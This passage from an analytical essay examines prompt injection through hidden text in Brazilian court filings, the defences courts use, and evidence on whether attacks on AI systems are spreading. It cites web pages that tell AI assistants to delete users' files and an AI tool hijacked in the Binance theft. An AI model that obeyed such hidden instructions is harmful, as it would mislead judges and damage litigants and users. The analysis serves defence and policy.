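A court can look for hidden text before its AI tool reads a filing, or it can rely on people to check what the tool produces. Sagin concludes from public documents that Brazilian courts depend mainly on human review and logs rather than on filters for incoming files. In 2025, the state court of Rondônia adopted a broader set of measures, including security tests of new systems and expert examination of suspicious documents. It also converts documents to plain text, but on its own this conversion can make matters worse by removing the evidence that a sentence was hidden.

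A safer method is to turn each page into an image, read the text from the image and compare it with the text stored in the file. The comparison reveals white text and doctored fonts. The court can give the model only the text from the image, which is what a person would see. Bicakci's design also preserves evidence by recording anything suspicious instead of silently deleting it.

This comparison produces some false alarms because scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer for searching, and software sometimes misreads a character. If one filing in 150,000 contains a hidden command, the rate the STJ confirmed in its own files, a check that wrongly flags one filing in 1,000 will raise 150 false alarms for every real attack. The court therefore needs a quick way to inspect the flagged passages. Visible instructions would still reach the model, but the other party can see those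 and object.

A judge who reviews a draft carefully can still miss an omission, just as the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions with the mammograms in front of them. Ramos Neto and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue in the CONPEDI volume that an injection that succeeds unnoticed proves the judge did not carry out the critical review that Brazil's rules require. The duty to review makes clear that the judge is responsible for the decision, but it does not enable the judge to see a hidden sentence.

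The opposing party has the strongest motive to look for a hidden request in a court document. In the Ibirité case, the bank's lawyers, not the court, found the hidden request. This safeguard depends on the other side receiving the original electronic file rather than a printout or a cleaned copy. It is missing from most debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6 percent of defendants respond.

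## How likely are such attacks to spread?

These defences matter more if attacks are common. Hidden text written for AI has already spread beyond isolated cases and will probably become more common. Calculated attacks on cars, such as specially designed stickers, will probably stay rare as long as saboteurs have easier ways to do the same damage.

### The case for spread

Those who expect more attacks point first to the growing number of decisions that involve AI models. Each of these decisions may give someone a reason to interfere.

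Many of these decisions also depend on the same few models, which Comiter calls a "monoculture", so attackers can reuse a method that works. In 2019, content filters and common vision tasks already relied on shared models, while companies developing driverless cars mostly built their own. Attackers can therefore usually study the model behind a court's tool more easily than the one in a car.

Attacks also need little skill or access. Lohn noted that anyone could download attack programs for free, and prompt injection doesn't require a program. Attacks that take little effort can be worthwhile even if few succeed. Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* describes a contest with $170,000 in prizes, in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. A criminal who sent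 the same email to thousands of AI assistants would probably do worse than contestants who could adapt to each target, but might still make a profit.

Capable AI makes weaknesses easier to find. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that AI had "made finding weaknesses cheap, while fixing them still runs at human speed". Google DeepMind's tests with teams of attacking agents support this for language models, since stronger attackers broke through more often.

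But AI also makes ordinary hacking easier. If it halves the effort needed both to steal a password and to fool a model, stealing the password remains the better choice wherever it was before. On this argument, attacks would become more common overall, but would not necessarily shift towards models.

### The sceptical case

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems that contain learned models, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised special defences. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. The phishing pages that confused a commercial detector used tricks known for decades.

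In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam filter, which combines learned models with conventional checks in several layers. The first layers block mass attacks, such as those that send many queries to learn how a model responds. The system also delays its decisions, so spammers get little of the feedback that attacks in research papers often rely on.

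Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of those papers gave any cost in money.

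The amount of research is a poor guide to the amount of crime. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) reported more than 2,300 papers on attacking machine learning in six years, while almost 90 percent of surveyed organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. If attacks had been as common as papers, many of these organisations would probably have suffered them, although some may not have noticed.

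Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim, so it adds little independent support.

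Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that an attacker with enough access to design a perfect attack usually has an easier option. Someone with access to a hospital's computers could alter a scan so that a model misdiagnoses the patient, but changing the diagnosis in the medical record would be simpler.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight prominent cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. Most were research demonstrations or weaknesses reported to the company concerned. Criminals stole money in only one case, where they used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers suggest that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the fraud without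 any change to the model.

However, they do not expect this situation to last. If a company keeps improving its ordinary security and neglects its models, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to prepare now.

In transport, attackers still have many easier options than attacking AI. The people who stopped trains across Poland needed only radio transmitters. Someone who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign or drop a brick from a bridge, and both methods also work on cars with human drivers.

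### Which attackers have a reason to try?

An attack is worth trying, in purely financial terms, if:

b × G > C + r × F

Here b is how much the attack raises the attacker's chance of success, G is the value of that success, C is the cost of the attack, r is the risk of being caught and F is the penalty. Even then, a rational attacker will choose another method if it offers a better return.

In the Parauapebas case, G was a claim of about R$842,500, F was a fine of 10 percent of that amount, and C was close to zero. If the court had an even chance of finding the hidden text, the attempt would be profitable on average if it raised the chance of winning the full claim by more than 5 percentage points. If the court found only one such text in ten, the threshold would fall to 1 point. In practice, the attempt is less profitable for a lawyer, who keeps only part of any award and may be suspended.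 Still, a fine of this size is a weak deterrent unless courts find a large share of the hidden text.

The table compares four kinds of attacker. The entries are rough judgments.

| Attacker | Possible gain | Cost and skill | Risk of being caught | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Winning a particular case | Almost none | High once someone finds the text, because the filing bears a name | Few |
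| Vandal | Amusement or protest | Low for a crude mark, high for a pattern that works on an unknown car | Moderate on a public street | Stealing or painting over the sign |
| Criminal group | Money, often from many victims | Can pay for skilled help | Lower across borders | Stolen passwords, fraud, deepfakes |
| State | Money, secrets or disruption | Can afford months of preparation | Little risk of arrest, some of retaliation | Intrusion, jamming, explosives |

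Litigants have by far the clearest incentive to try such an attack. They can gain a lot, the attempt takes a minute, and the court has to accept the document they file. Other ways of cheating, such as forging evidence, usually take more work.

A vandal who doctors a road sign can't choose the victim and may see no effect, since most published sticker attacks failed on commercial cars. Criminals have little to gain from a random crash. An insurance fraudster might profit from making the car behind brake suddenly, but can already do that by braking.

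States have the skill for more elaborate attacks, but they also use simple methods when these work. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, using methods that ranged from phishing emails to getting their own IT workers hired by the target. A state might choose a doctored road sign if it wanted an assassination to look like an accident. Herpig warned that such an attack would be hard to trace, which also makes it the kind least likely to enter the public record.

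These incentives explain much, but not all, of the difference between courts and roads. A filing stays in the court's records, where someone can search it months later, while an attacker can peel off a sticker the same night. Courts also receive millions of filings, and most cars still have a human driver who can read a stop sign.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered program. In September, a fake recruiter gave another engineer a test assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

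Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the Binance hack was the use of the victim's AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other methods, such as the fake recruiter and stolen passwords, were familiar, and Segal said "none of it required a model". Segal called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

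The theft shows that attackers will use a victim's AI when it gives them access they lack. However, the hackers may have taken over a tool with too many permissions without deceiving a model. The theft therefore fits the sceptics' view that attackers prefer ordinary intrusion, but also the warning that every AI tool with access to other systems gives intruders another way in.

### Incident databases and threat reports

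Totals in incident databases are rising, but this is not evidence that attacks on AI models have increased, because the totals also include accidents and crimes committed using AI. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the earlier roundup for November to January. In a count for 2025 that TechRound attributes to the news site Cybernews, 179 of 346 cases involved deepfakes, which mostly deceive people rather than models.

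According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google and the security company Forcepoint both found web pages containing hidden instructions for AI systems. Google measured a 32 percent increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period and the starting number may have been very small.

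Most of these attempts were crude. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, attributed most of them to individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Forcepoint found the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

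These findings match what happened in the courts, where simple hidden text also came first. They don't show whether the pattern holds on roads, because a scan of web pages can't detect a doctored sign.

### Why quiet successes are missing

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its list of about 19,000 AI incidents and hazards from news articles. Both therefore leave out attacks that nobody notices.

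This distorts the success rate as well as the total. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that litigants make 1,000 attempts to influence courts' AI tools. 900 are crude and all fail, while 100 are well hidden and half of them change a decision. If courts discover 10 percent of the crude attempts and 1 percent of the hidden ones, the record will contain about 91 attempts and, most likely, either one success or none, even though 50 decisions changed. The absence of a known success in court is therefore weak evidence that hidden text doesn't work.

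Victims may also keep quiet. Segal noted that an employee who suspects a fake recruiter has to admit to job-hunting to report it. A lawyer whose AI tool missed an argument because of hidden text would have a similar reason not to tell the client. Early reports can be incomplete. The day after Binance disclosed the theft, The National reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack, but four days later Binance published its account of the hijacked tool.

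Publicity can make attacks seem to spread faster than they do. Brazilian courts that started looking for white text after the Parauapebas fine would have found more cases even if the number of attempts had stayed the same.

### The early predictions in 2026

The warnings of 2019 and 2020 have had mixed success.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comiter: tape on stop signs could bring a city's transport to its knees | Not borne out | Nobody has done it, and most sticker attacks on commercial cars failed in tests |
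| Comiter: almost anyone will be able to attack AI | Borne out for text, not for cars | A litigant without a lawyer could hide an instruction, but patterns for unknown cars remain unreliable |
| Comiter: criminals will attack police AI | Undecided | The evidence comes mainly from laboratories, and a successful criminal would avoid notice |
| Herpig: AI will move into courts | Borne out | Courts in Brazil and the United States use it |
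| Herpig: errors will spread through chains of models | Undecided | At Binance an AI tool helped intruders spread, but not through one model's errors misleading another |
| Lohn: attacks on machine learning will become common | Undecided | Crude attacks are common, but there is little public evidence of calculated ones |
| Lohn: defences inside models will keep failing against skilled attackers | Borne out | Adapted attacks defeated most published defences for language models in 2025 |

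Comiter correctly predicted that ordinary people would become able to carry out attacks. He expected one-click tools to make this possible, but prompt injection did instead, and none of the three warnings described it.
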